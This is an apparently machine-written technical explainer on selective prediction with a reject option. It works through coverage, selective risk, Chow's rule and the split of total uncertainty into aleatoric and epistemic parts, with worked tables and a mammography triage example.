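# Selective prediction with a reject option based on total predictive uncertainty

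## Terms and measures for models that may decline to answer

Selective prediction lets a machine learning model decline to answer when an error looks too likely. Researchers also call it classification with a reject option, or learning with abstention. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, traces the idea to work that C. K. Chow published in 1957. A selective predictor combines a predictor, which maps an input such as an image to a label, with a rule that determines whether to release that label. In most systems the rule compares a single score with a threshold, so much of the research concerns which score to use and where to set the threshold.

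In the Dutch breast cancer screening programme, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a scheme, tested by Sarah Verboom of Radboud University Medical Center and colleagues, in which an AI model reads some of the exams alone. For each exam, the model produced a probability of malignancy and an estimate of how uncertain that probability was. If the uncertainty was below a threshold, the model's output alone determined whether to recall the woman for further tests. Otherwise, two radiologists read the exam. The team applied the scheme retrospectively to 41,469 exams from 2003 to 2018, choosing the thresholds on one half of the data and testing them on the other.

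The model handled 38% of the exams alone. The recall rate was 23.6 per 1,000 exams, compared with 23.9 under double reading, and the cancer detection rate was 6.6 per 1,000, compared with 6.7. The model was better at telling cancers from healthy exams when the uncertainty estimate counted the exams as certain. The probability that a cancer scored higher than a healthy exam was 0.96 among those exams and 0.87 among the rest.

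Coverage is the share of inputs on which the predictor answers, here 38%. Selective risk is the average loss on those answered inputs. Under zero-one loss, which charges 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, selective risk is the error rate among the answers:

selective risk = (errors among answered inputs ÷ all inputs) ÷ coverage

Without the division by coverage, a predictor could push the figure down merely by answering less often.

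Two of the Dutch exams illustrate coverage and selective risk. A 67-year-old woman with an invasive cancer had a malignancy score too low for recall, but an uncertainty of 0.86, so the scheme would have sent her exam to the radiologists. That lowers coverage and avoids an error. A 52-year-old woman had a low malignancy score and an uncertainty of 0.57, which counted as certain, so the scheme would have cleared her. The original readers had found a ductal carcinoma in situ, a cancer still confined to the milk ducts, so clearing her counts as an error in the selective risk.

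Strictly speaking, the Dutch scheme defers, meaning that it hands the input to a particular person or system, whose own errors and cost then count. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) gives a typical deferral cost as a fixed amount β for consulting an expert, plus a penalty α if the expert is wrong. A model that abstains gives no prediction and incurs a reject cost c, which doesn't depend on who handles the input next. If a wrong answer has a cost of 1 and the reject cost is 0.2, five abstentions have the same total cost as one error.

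### Ten inputs and a moving threshold

Suppose a classifier labels ten images. Its confidence for each image is the highest probability it assigns to any label. In a neural network, these probabilities usually come from the softmax, a final step that turns raw scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. The rule "answer only when the highest softmax output exceeds a threshold" is called softmax response. The table lists the ten images in order of decreasing confidence. The last two columns of each row give the coverage and selective risk if the classifier answers for that image and all those above it.

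| Image | Confidence | Outcome | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | 10% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.97 | right | 20% | 0 |
| 3 | 0.94 | right | 30% | 0 |
| 4 | 0.90 | wrong | 40% | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.86 | right | 50% | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.80 | right | 60% | 0.17 |
| 7 | 0.73 | right | 70% | 0.14 |
| 8 | 0.66 | wrong | 80% | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.58 | right | 90% | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.52 | wrong | 100% | 0.30 |

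The table below gives results for three thresholds. Each value in the loss columns is the number of errors plus c times the number of abstentions, all divided by ten.

| Threshold | Answered | Errors | Coverage | Selective risk | Cost per image, c = 0.2 | Cost per image, c = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 3 | 0 | 30% | 0 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 0.85 | 5 | 1 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.70 | 7 | 1 | 70% | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

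The strict threshold of 0.93 gives the lowest loss when the penalty for abstaining, c, is 0.2, and the lenient threshold of 0.70 does when c is 0.4. Chow's rule, which assumes known label probabilities, would set the threshold at 1 − c.

*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) describes the usual trade-off, in which rejecting more inputs lowers both selective risk and coverage. For the ten images, however, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.85 increases the risk from 0.14 to 0.20, because it rejects two correct predictions and keeps the confident mistake on image 4. Rejection helps only to the extent that the errors are the predictions with the lowest confidence.

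Plotting selective risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve:

```
risk
0.30 |                                                 *
0.25 |                   *                   *
0.20 |                        *                   *
0.15 |                             *    *
0.10 |
0.05 |
0.00 |    *    *    *
     +--------------------------------------------------
         10   20   30   40   50   60   70   80   90  100
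                        coverage (%)
```

The area under this curve (AURC) summarizes it in one number, and lower is better. For a finite list, *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) calculates AURC as the mean of the selective risks at each step. The ten values in the last column of the first table give an AURC of 0.153. The same seven right and three wrong answers would give 0.065 if all three errors came last, and 0.30 on average if the order were random.

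An error higher in the list adds more to the area, because it counts in the selective risk at its own position and at every position below. The error at confidence 0.90 contributes about 72% of the area, and the one at 0.52 contributes less than 7%. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) points out that the area estimates the expected selective risk at a coverage picked uniformly at random, so it is a rough guide for a user who will run the system at only one coverage.

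### Doubt about the label and doubt about the probabilities

A single trained network returns one set of label probabilities per image, such as 60% abnormal and 40% normal. These probabilities measure uncertainty about the label, but not how uncertain the probabilities themselves are. A network trained on a handful of similar images can return the same 60% as one trained on thousands.

A second-order distribution is a probability distribution over possible label distributions. For one image, it might put half its weight on "90% abnormal" and half on "30% abnormal". Averaging over it gives the predictive distribution, which here is 60% abnormal. In Bayesian statistics, both distributions follow from a posterior, which weights every candidate model by how plausible it is given the training data and a prior assumption. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy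 deep learning*, note that nobody can compute this posterior exactly except for the simplest networks.

An ensemble is the common substitute. Engineers train several networks on the same task from different random starting weights, and run each new image through all of them. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, treat the resulting sets of probabilities as a sample from the second-order distribution, and their plain average as an approximation of the predictive distribution. With M networks giving probabilities p₁(y), …, p_M(y) for label y, the average is

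p̄(y) = (p₁(y) + … + p_M(y)) ÷ M

Gillis and Trappenberg rate ensembles of fully separate networks as the best available method of this kind, with little gain from using more than five. The approximation depends on the networks differing from one another. If they all make the same error, the sample will show little uncertainty about the probabilities even though the answer is wrong.

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy at every confidence level, so that it is right on 90% of the inputs to which it assigns a confidence of 0.9. On the ten images, average confidence is 0.795 and accuracy is 0.70, which suggests overconfidence, but ten cases are far too few to tell. Expected calibration error, a common measure, groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins.

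A classifier can be well calibrated without ranking its errors last, and vice versa. Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, compared a single network with an ensemble of two on 917 images of cervical cells. The ensemble had a higher calibration error (0.034 against 0.025) but about half the AURC (0.0022 against 0.0045). It could also answer 72.8% of the images before its first mistake, against 18.3% for the single network. These two percentages are fragile because each depends only on the model's most confident error. The lower AURC is better supported, since it appeared in all five splits of the data. The ensemble also missed 14 abnormal images, while the single network missed 10. That difference matters a good deal in cancer screening, but zero-one loss does not capture it.

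### Three uncertainties as expected losses

Hofman and colleagues define three kinds of uncertainty using one thought experiment, in which a learner must predict a label and incurs a loss if it is wrong.

Total uncertainty is the loss to expect when the learner makes the best choice it can from the predictive distribution. Now suppose that someone reveals the true label probabilities before the choice. Some loss remains, because even a learner with the right probabilities cannot foresee how a chancy case will turn out. Averaged over all the label distributions the learner considers possible, that remaining loss is the aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is the part of the expected loss that the revelation removes. It follows directly that

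total uncertainty = aleatoric uncertainty + epistemic uncertainty

Under zero-one loss the best choice is the most probable label, and the formulas for an ensemble are short:

- total = 1 − max p̄(y), one minus the highest averaged probability
- aleatoric = the average over the members of (1 − max p_m(y))
- epistemic = total − aleatoric, which equals the average of the members' highest probabilities minus the highest averaged probability

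Epistemic uncertainty cannot be negative, because the maximum of an average never exceeds the average of the maxima. An example with three images and four networks shows how the formulas behave.

| Image | Probability of "abnormal" from each network | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| B | 0.9, 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
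| C | 0.9, 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

Images A and B have the same total uncertainty, so any threshold on it treats them alike. More training data could resolve the networks' disagreement about image B, but the ensemble's predictions give no reason to expect any improvement on image A. On image C the networks give different probabilities, yet epistemic uncertainty is zero because all four give the same label the highest probability, so learning which network is right would not change the predicted label. Hofman and colleagues point out this property of the zero-one version.

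The formula for total uncertainty depends on the loss. Under logarithmic loss, which scores all the predicted probabilities and not just the chosen label, total uncertainty is the entropy of the predictive distribution, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the labels. With two labels, entropy and one minus the highest probability rank inputs in the same order. The Dutch mammography scheme used the entropy of the mean malignancy score for the most suspicious region, so in effect it set a threshold on total uncertainty.

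All these quantities are the learner's own estimates, which may be wrong. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates them from their true counterparts. For epistemic uncertainty, the true counterpart is regret, a predictor's extra loss compared with the best predictor that knows the true label probabilities. For image A the estimated epistemic uncertainty is zero, but if the true probability of "abnormal" is 0.1, the regret is 0.8, because the ensemble's choice is wrong 90% of the time and the best choice is wrong 10% of the time. Regret can't be measured on ordinary datasets, which have one label per image, so the paper uses datasets in which many people labelled the same image and takes the share of people who chose each label as its true probability.

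The division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on the model. Gillis and Trappenberg call it a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as either type depending on the class of models and the features they receive. For example, uncertainty that looks irreducible from one view of a breast may disappear once the model receives a second view.

### Is a threshold on total uncertainty enough?

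Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, state the standard Bayesian rule for a fixed reject cost c, which is to answer when total uncertainty is at most c and abstain otherwise. Hofman and colleagues prove a related result for the whole range of coverages. They show that ranking inputs by their expected loss gives the best expected curve, and total uncertainty is the learner's estimate of that loss. If total uncertainty is calibrated, is a threshold on it the best possible rule, or can another score do better?

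The two results concern the expected loss on each single input, so they do not settle the question. Calibration is a weaker condition that requires agreement only on average over inputs that share a confidence level, and some of those inputs may be much riskier than others. The goal matters too, since Paplhám and colleagues show that a user who wants to limit regret should put the threshold on epistemic uncertainty. A score calibrated on one hospital's images may also lose its calibration under distribution shift, when the images come from a different scanner or population.

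Proofs can establish which rule is best under stated assumptions, and finite-sample guarantees show how much error control remains when the threshold is set from a limited number of labelled examples. Experiments are needed to show whether real networks come close enough to the assumptions. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) found that a single ordinary network was highly competitive with far more elaborate methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, when they rejected inputs mainly by total uncertainty. Tests on shifted data and on language models challenge calibration more than such a benchmark does. Studies of systems that hand hard cases to people are relevant to the other assumption, a fixed reject cost, because those people also make mistakes.

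## Chow's rule when the label probabilities are known

C. K. Chow developed the rule for machines that read numerals and symbols printed in magnetic ink on cheques and other business documents. A read head turned each character into an electrical signal. Because of worn printing and electrical noise, the signal rarely matched the ideal one for any character, so the machine had to either make its best guess or reject the character for a rescan or a manual check. Agrawala (1977) reprinted Chow's 1957 and 1970 papers on the subject in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*.

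The 1957 paper assigns a loss to every combination of true character and decision, because reading a four as an asterisk may be less serious than reading it as a nine. The optimal machine makes the decision with the lowest expected loss, and rejection is one of the options. The 1970 paper simplifies this to one loss for all errors and one for all rejections, and derives how the error rate falls as the machine rejects more characters.

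### The rule for a single input

Suppose the true probability p(y | x) of every label y is available for an input x. Under zero-one loss, answering with label y has an expected loss of 1 − p(y | x). The best answer is therefore the most probable label, with an expected loss of 1 − max p(y | x). Abstaining costs c whatever the label turns out to be. Answering is at least as good as abstaining exactly when

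1 − max p(y | x) ≤ c, or equivalently max p(y | x) ≥ 1 − c

The choice on one input does not restrict the choice on any other, and the average loss is the average of the losses on single inputs. A rule that always makes the choice with the lower expected loss therefore has the lowest possible average loss. When the two expected losses are equal, either choice will do.

When the true label probabilities are known, there is no epistemic uncertainty, so 1 − max p(y | x) is the total uncertainty. Chow's rule compares this total with a threshold. The table shows the rule applied to an image that is either normal or abnormal, with c = 0.2.

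| Probability of "abnormal" | Expected loss of the best answer | Loss from abstaining | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.20 | answer "abnormal" |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | abstain |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | abstain |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.20 | answer "normal" |

With two labels and a loss of c = 0.2 for abstaining, the classifier abstains whenever the probability of a given label lies between 0.2 and 0.8. Raising c narrows this interval, which disappears at c = 0.5 because the more probable label is right at least half the time. With K labels, the highest probability is at least 1/K, so the best answer has an expected loss of at most 1 − 1/K, and abstaining never lowers the expected loss once c reaches that value. For the ten digits the limit is 0.9, so a digit classifier could still reasonably abstain at c = 0.7 if its best guess had only a 25% chance of being right, which is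 an expected loss of 0.75.

### What each rejection buys

Chow's 1970 paper includes an example with two equally common classes and a single measurement, normally distributed with the same spread in each class. The optimal rule abstains within a certain distance of the midpoint between the two class averages. If the averages are two standard deviations apart and c = 0.2, that distance is 0.69 standard deviations. A classifier that always answers errs on 15.9% of inputs. With the reject option, it abstains on 33.4% of all inputs and errs on 4.5%, so its selective risk, the error rate among the inputs it answers, is 6.8%. The average loss, counting 0.2 for each abstention, falls from 0.159 to 0.112.

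On average, about one in three of the rejected inputs would have been an error, but this fraction falls as more inputs are rejected. Chow proves that, at a reject cost of c, the slope of the error rate against the reject rate is −c. At c = 0.2, one in five of the last inputs rejected would have been an error. This is the break-even rate, so rejecting more inputs would raise the total cost. Chow notes that this agrees with practical experience, in which removing the last few errors requires rejecting many inputs.

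The same relation gives the error rate without anyone checking an answer. If R(t) is the share of inputs the optimal rule rejects when the reject cost is t, then

error rate at c = (area under R(t) from t = 0 to t = c) − c × R(c)

This was attractive in 1970, because finding errors usually meant having people inspect the characters, while the machine could count its own rejections.

### Other losses and unequal costs

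Nothing in the derivation depends on zero-one loss. For a general loss, the quantity to compare with c is the conditional risk, which is the expected loss of the best available answer for that input:

r(x) = the minimum over answers a of Σ p(y | x) × loss(y, a)

The highest label probability may then be a poor guide to when to abstain. Suppose a disease has three stages, and the loss is the number of stages by which the answer is wrong. One patient has probability 0.5 of being in stage 1 and 0.5 of being in stage 2. Another has probability 0.5 for stage 1 and 0.5 for stage 3. The highest probability is 0.5 for both patients, but the conditional risk is 0.5 for the first and 1 for the second. With a reject cost of 0.7, the optimal rule therefore answers for the first patient and abstains for the second.

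In regression, the usual loss is the squared error. The best prediction is then the mean of the possible values, and its expected loss is their variance. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2023) prove in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* that the optimal rule abstains when the variance exceeds the reject cost, which they allow to differ from input to input. The reject cost must be in squared units, so in a temperature forecast a cost of 4 means abstaining when the standard deviation is above 2 degrees. The limit of 1 − 1/K has no counterpart here unless the values have a limited range, because the variance can otherwise be arbitrarily large.

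Unequal error costs matter most in fields such as medicine. Let a false alarm cost F, a missed disease cost M and an abstention cost c, and let p be the probability of disease. Answering "disease" has an expected loss of (1 − p)F, and answering "healthy" has an expected loss of pM. Comparing each with c gives two thresholds:

- answer "disease" if p ≥ 1 − c/F
- answer "healthy" if p ≤ c/M
- abstain in between

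With F = 1, M = 10 and c = 0.2, the classifier answers "disease" when the probability of disease is at least 0.8, answers "healthy" when it is at most 0.02, and abstains in between. For a patient with a 10% probability of disease, the rule with equal losses for both errors would answer "healthy" with 90% confidence. Here that answer has an expected loss of 1, compared with 0.2 for abstaining.

*What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (Hu, 2011) gives these thresholds and the condition for abstaining to be worthwhile, c < FM/(F + M). With equal costs of 1 the limit is 0.5, as before, and in the example it is about 0.91. Hu also covers the case in which the cost of rejecting depends on the true class. A two-class problem then has six costs but only two thresholds, so many different sets of costs lead to the same decisions, and a classifier's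 behaviour alone doesn't determine a unique set of costs.

### Three ways to state the goal

A reject cost can be hard to state, especially when errors and abstentions are measured in different units, such as injuries and hours of staff time. The user may find it easier to name an acceptable error rate or a minimum share of cases that the machine must decide. Franc, Prusa and Voracek compare the resulting optimization problems in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*.

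| Formulation | What the user states | What the optimal rule achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-based | a reject cost | the lowest average loss, counting abstentions |
| Bounded improvement | a cap on selective risk | the highest coverage within the cap |
| Bounded abstention | a required coverage | the lowest selective risk at that coverage |

They prove that all three have a solution of the same form. The predictor gives the answer with the lowest expected loss. The selection rule answers when the conditional risk is below a threshold, abstains when it is above, and may choose at random when the two are equal.

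Replacing any answer with one that has a lower expected loss leaves coverage unchanged and cannot raise the selective risk, so the best predictor is the same in all three problems. The remaining choice is which inputs to answer.

The best rule for a required coverage answers inputs in order of increasing conditional risk until it reaches that coverage. If a rule instead answered some inputs with high risk and abstained on an equally large group with lower risk, swapping the two groups would lower the selective risk without changing the coverage.

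A cap on selective risk limits the average conditional risk over answered inputs. With a cap of 5%, an input with a conditional risk of 1% is 4 points below the cap and can partly offset an input with a risk of 20%, which is 15 points above it. To maximize coverage, the rule again accepts inputs in order of increasing risk, stopping when accepting more would push the average above the cap. The threshold is usually well above the cap because it limits the highest risk among answered inputs rather than the average. Setting the threshold equal to the cap would satisfy the requirement but usually reject inputs that could have been answered within it.

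In the example with two normal curves, a threshold of 0.2 on the conditional risk is optimal for a reject cost of 0.2, for a cap of 6.8% on selective risk, and for a required coverage of 66.6%. Choosing a coverage therefore implies a reject cost. When the reject cost c is given, the threshold is c, but for the other two goals it has to be calculated from the distribution of inputs, because it depends on how common easy and hard inputs are.

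Franc, Prusa and Voracek credit the cost-based formulation to Chow's 1970 paper and the other two to Pietraszek's 2005 work on two-class problems. However, Chow's 1957 paper already proves that the same kind of threshold gives the lowest error rate for a given reject rate. For zero-one loss, this is the bounded-abstention result, because minimizing the error rate at a fixed coverage also minimizes the selective risk. The 2023 version of Franc, Prusa and Voracek's paper extends the result to any loss. It also shows that the selection rule keeps its form when the predictor is not the best one, provided that the threshold applies to the conditional risk of that predictor's actual answers.

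### Ties at the threshold

Another example in Chow's 1970 paper shows when the random choice applies. Two classes are equally common. The measurement is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in class 1, and between 0.5 and 2.5 in class 2. The measurement determines the class except in the overlap, from 0.5 to 1, where class 1 always has probability 2/3 and every input therefore has a conditional risk of 1/3. The overlap contains 37.5% of all inputs.

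A plain threshold must either accept all the inputs in the overlap or reject them all, so it can answer 62.5% of inputs with no errors or all inputs with an error rate of 12.5%. If the user requires 80% coverage, the optimal rule answers everything outside the overlap and a randomly chosen 47% of the inputs inside it, for a selective risk of 7.3%. If the user instead caps the selective risk at 5%, the rule answers 29% of the overlap and reaches 73.5% coverage, compared with 62.5% for a plain threshold.

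The optimality conditions fix only how much of the tied group gets an answer, so in this example a designer could answer in one part of the overlap and abstain in the rest instead of choosing at random. Random choice is unavoidable when the tied inputs are identical, as may happen with only a few yes-or-no features. It is never needed with a stated reject cost, because answering and abstaining then have the same expected loss at the threshold. It is also rarely needed when the conditional risk varies continuously, since hardly any input falls exactly on the threshold.

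### Learning which side of the threshold an input is on

The selection rule depends only on how the conditional risks rank the inputs and where the threshold falls in that ranking. Any score that ranks the inputs the same way can therefore replace the risk if the threshold is adjusted to match. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives the example of a ratio of two probability densities that shrinks exponentially as the risk grows. Thresholding that ratio can reproduce Chow's rule for any reject cost.

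For a single fixed c, the rule doesn't even require knowing the order. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, point out that with two labels and c = 0.2, the decision is the same whether the probability of the positive label is 0.88 or 0.96. The decision depends only on whether that probability is above 0.8, below 0.2 or in between. This suggests learning directly whether the probability is above each threshold, without estimating the probability itself.

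Ordinary classifiers can learn the two thresholds in Chow's rule if training penalizes the two kinds of error differently. Let the loss be α for a false positive and 1 − α for a false negative. If p is the probability of the positive label, predicting "positive" has an expected loss of α(1 − p), and predicting "negative" has an expected loss of (1 − α)p. "Positive" has the lower expected loss exactly when p is greater than α. Two classifiers, one trained with α = 0.8 and the other with α = 0.2, can therefore reproduce Chow's rule for c = 0.2. If both predict the same label, the system gives that answer, and if they disagree, it abstains.

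With K labels, the method trains one classifier per label to decide whether that label's probability exceeds 1 − c. The system answers if exactly one classifier's output is positive and abstains otherwise. If c is below 0.5, at most one label can have a probability above 1 − c, but imperfect classifiers may still produce more than one positive output. Charoenphakdee and colleagues prove that minimizing their training loss leads to Chow's rule exactly when the underlying two-class loss is classification-calibrated, meaning that minimizing it gives the best ordinary classifier. Losses such as the hinge and sigmoid losses can therefore be used, even though the label probabilities can't be recovered from their minimizers.

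Cheng and colleagues use a similar idea for regression. They train a rejector alongside the regression model, treating "answer or abstain" as a classification problem. For each training example, the squared error of the prediction is the weight in favour of abstaining, and c is the weight in favour of answering. Once the regression model predicts the mean, the squared errors for similar inputs average to the variance, so the rejector learns whether the variance exceeds c without estimating the variance itself. Early in training, though, the errors may be so large that the rejector learns to reject everything.

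Charoenphakdee and colleagues tested their method at reject costs from 0.10 to 0.40, with ten trials per setting. On two-class data with clean labels, the hinge version was one of the two best methods. With 25% of the training labels randomly flipped, the sigmoid version had the lowest loss in most cases. On multiclass data, a standard softmax classifier had almost the same loss at every reject cost, apparently because its confidence estimates were too high for it to reject ambiguous inputs, even with extra data to correct them. The results show that the method works on real data, but they don't isolate the benefit of avoiding probability estimates. The sigmoid version also used a different training loss, which the researchers chose partly because it handles wrong labels well.

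The method also has the practical drawback that the model must be retrained whenever the reject cost c changes, because c is part of the training loss. Good probability estimates would work for any c. Franc, Prusa and Voracek avoid retraining by learning a separate score that ranks inputs by their expected loss, so the user can change the threshold afterwards.

### The assumption behind the proofs

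All these optimality results assume that the true label probabilities are known. Hu states this assumption explicitly and accepts that it may never hold in practice. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says that knowing the probabilities exactly is impossible in practice. Learning only which side of the threshold an input falls on does not solve this problem, since a classifier trained on limited data can put the input on the wrong side.

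An error in the probabilities matters only if it changes the decision. If a model gives its predicted label a probability of 0.96 when the true probability is 0.88, Chow's rule with c = 0.2 still makes the right decision. If the model gives 0.9 when the true probability is 0.7, the system answers with an expected loss of 0.3, although abstaining would have limited the loss to 0.2. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds can help if, for example, a model is overconfident about one class and underconfident about another.

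Chow's formula for calculating the error rate from the rejections is vulnerable to the same problem. Fukunaga and Kessell tested it on simulated data from normal distributions in a 1972 paper, which Agrawala's volume also reprints. When they estimated the distributions' parameters from samples, the formula underestimated the error rate, and its accuracy depended on how many samples they had for each dimension of the data.

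Chow's result assumes that the true label probabilities are known. Total and aleatoric uncertainty are then equal, so a threshold on either gives the same decisions. The result therefore does not show which score to use when the learner is unsure of the probabilities, and that choice needs a separate argument.

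## Why total uncertainty suffices when abstaining has a fixed cost

Chow's rule can still be used when the label probabilities are uncertain. The learner averages the possible label distributions, weighting each by its plausibility, and applies the rule to the average. If abstaining has a fixed cost and the goal is to minimize average loss, no other feature of the uncertainty can improve the decision.

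Two inputs, A and B, could each belong to class 1 or class 2. For A, every plausible model gives class 1 a probability of 0.7. For B, the learner puts 70% of its belief on a model that gives class 1 a probability of 1, and 30% on a model that gives class 2 a probability of 1.

| Input | Predictive distribution | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
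| B | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

At any fixed reject cost, the learner has no reason to treat inputs A and B differently, because the answer "class 1" has a 30% chance of being wrong for both. It should abstain on both at a reject cost of 0.2 and answer both at 0.4. Knowing which model is right would remove all the uncertainty about B and none about A, but the learner has to decide with the knowledge it has now.

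### Averaging over the learner's doubt

Let θ be one possible label distribution for an input, with θ_y the probability of label y. If θ is correct, the expected loss of an answer a is

L(a, θ) = Σ θ_y × loss(y, a)

Each probability enters this sum multiplied by a fixed number, so the expected loss is linear in θ. The average of a linear expression equals its value at the average. Averaging over the second-order distribution therefore gives

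average of L(a, θ) = Σ θ̄_y × loss(y, a) = L(a, θ̄)

where θ̄ is the predictive distribution. For input B, the answer "class 1" has a loss of 0 under one model and 1 under the other, and 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. That is also its expected loss for input A.

The best answer is the one with the lowest L(a, θ̄), and this lowest value is the total uncertainty. Abstaining costs c under every θ, so it also costs c on average. The learner should therefore answer when total uncertainty is at most c. Franc and Paplham call this the Bayesian reject-option predictor. They measure its performance by averaging the loss over the model's unknown parameters, the training data, the new input and its label. Let T be the total uncertainty for a given input and training set, and let S be 1 if the rule answers and 0 if it abstains. The expected loss is then

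S × T + (1 − S) × c

The expected loss on an input is lowest if the learner predicts (S = 1) when total uncertainty T is below the abstention cost c and abstains (S = 0) when T is above c. As in Chow's proof, a rule that minimizes the expected loss on each input also minimizes the average over inputs. Chow's rule is the special case in which the learner assigns probability 1 to a single label distribution.

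The argument depends on the learner having to choose its answer before finding out which θ is correct, so the minimum over answers comes after the averaging over θ. Aleatoric uncertainty reverses this order, taking the best answer for each θ separately and then averaging the losses. A minimum of several linear expressions is generally not linear, which is why aleatoric uncertainty can differ between inputs with the same predictive distribution. To achieve its value of 0 for input B, a learner would have to answer "class 1" when the first model is right and "class 2" when the other one is, which requires knowing which model is right.

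The same reasoning covers regression with squared loss, where total uncertainty is the variance of the predictive distribution. Franc and Paplham use an example in which the target follows a straight line plus noise. The noise has a known variance of 0.1 + 0.04(x + 8)², and the training inputs cluster around x = 0. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that the learner knows the intercept and that its belief about the slope has a standard deviation of 0.3. Doubt about the slope then adds 0.09x² to the variance. With a reject cost of 2, the rule gives these decisions:

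| Input x | Variance from noise | Variance from doubt about the slope | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 0.10 | 5.76 | 5.86 | abstain |
| −2 | 1.54 | 0.36 | 1.90 | answer |
| 0 | 2.66 | 0 | 2.66 | abstain |

At x = −8 there is almost no noise, but the input is so far from the training data that a small error in the slope becomes a large error in the prediction. At x = 0 the learner has no uncertainty about the line and abstains because of the noise. A threshold on only one component of the uncertainty would miss one of these cases.

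### Matching the score to the loss

The proof works for any loss, as long as the score uses the same loss as the decision. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) builds this requirement into its definition of predictive uncertainty, which is the expected loss of the best available action under the learner's current beliefs. Two people with the same beliefs may therefore need different measures if they face different decisions. On this view, specifying a loss also determines the uncertainty measure.

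Entropy is nevertheless a common default for classifiers, including those judged by their error rate. The table compares entropy with the chance of error for two inputs with three possible labels. The last column gives the total uncertainty under Brier loss, which sums the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcome.

| Predictive distribution | Chance of error | Entropy (nats) | Brier uncertainty |
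|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.56 |

The input in the lower row is safer to answer, but it has higher entropy because its remaining probability is spread over two labels. With a reject cost of 0.45 under zero-one loss, the system should answer the lower input and abstain on the upper one. No entropy threshold can do this, since any threshold low enough to reject the upper input also rejects the lower one. Brier uncertainty has the same problem.

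With only two labels, Brier uncertainty ranks inputs in the same order as entropy and the chance of error. Hofman and colleagues point out that the three measures can also differ very little on datasets with more labels if the uncertainty usually involves only a few of them. They give CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, as an example.

The agreement for two labels depends on both errors having the same cost. With the earlier costs of 1 for a false alarm and 10 for a missed disease, "disease" is the best answer both for a patient with a 50% probability of disease and for one with a 10% probability, but its expected loss is 0.5 for the first patient and 0.9 for the second. Entropy and the highest label probability both rank the two patients in the opposite order.

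### The best order for rejecting inputs

A user who has not settled on a reject cost may want a good trade-off at every coverage. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, prove that a fixed predictor minimizes the expected area under its loss-coverage curve by answering a set of test inputs in order of increasing expected loss.

Let r₁, …, r_n be the expected losses of n inputs in the order in which the predictor answers them. After k answers, the expected selective risk is the average of the first k losses. The area is the average of these values over k = 1, …, n, which apart from the factor 1/n is

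Σ over k of (r₁ + … + r_k) ÷ k

The loss r_j appears in every term from k = j onwards, divided by j, then j + 1, and so on up to n. Collecting its appearances turns the sum into

w₁r₁ + … + w_n r_n, where w_j = 1/j + 1/(j + 1) + … + 1/n

The weights decrease down the list. By the rearrangement inequality, the weighted sum of the losses is lowest when the smallest losses have the largest weights. If an input with a higher loss comes before one with a lower loss, swapping them moves the higher loss to a smaller weight and the lower loss to a larger one, which reduces the sum. Repeating such swaps until none remain puts the losses in increasing order.

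With three inputs, the weights are 1.83, 0.83 and 0.33. If the expected losses are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, answering the inputs in that order gives an expected area of 0.19, and the reverse order gives 0.34.

Franc, Prusa and Voracek proved that increasing order is also best for any single required coverage, so the result doesn't depend on the particular weights in the area. The same order is best for a user who cares only about coverages above 80%.

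The expected losses in the proof depend on the true label probabilities, which the learner doesn't know. But the area is a weighted sum of these losses, so averaging it over the learner's beliefs replaces each expected loss with the total uncertainty for that input. Because averaging is linear, this holds even if the learner's beliefs about different inputs are dependent. Ordering by total uncertainty is therefore the best the learner can do given its beliefs. Hofman and colleagues add that a poor approximation of the posterior makes the ranking less accurate and reduces the benefit.

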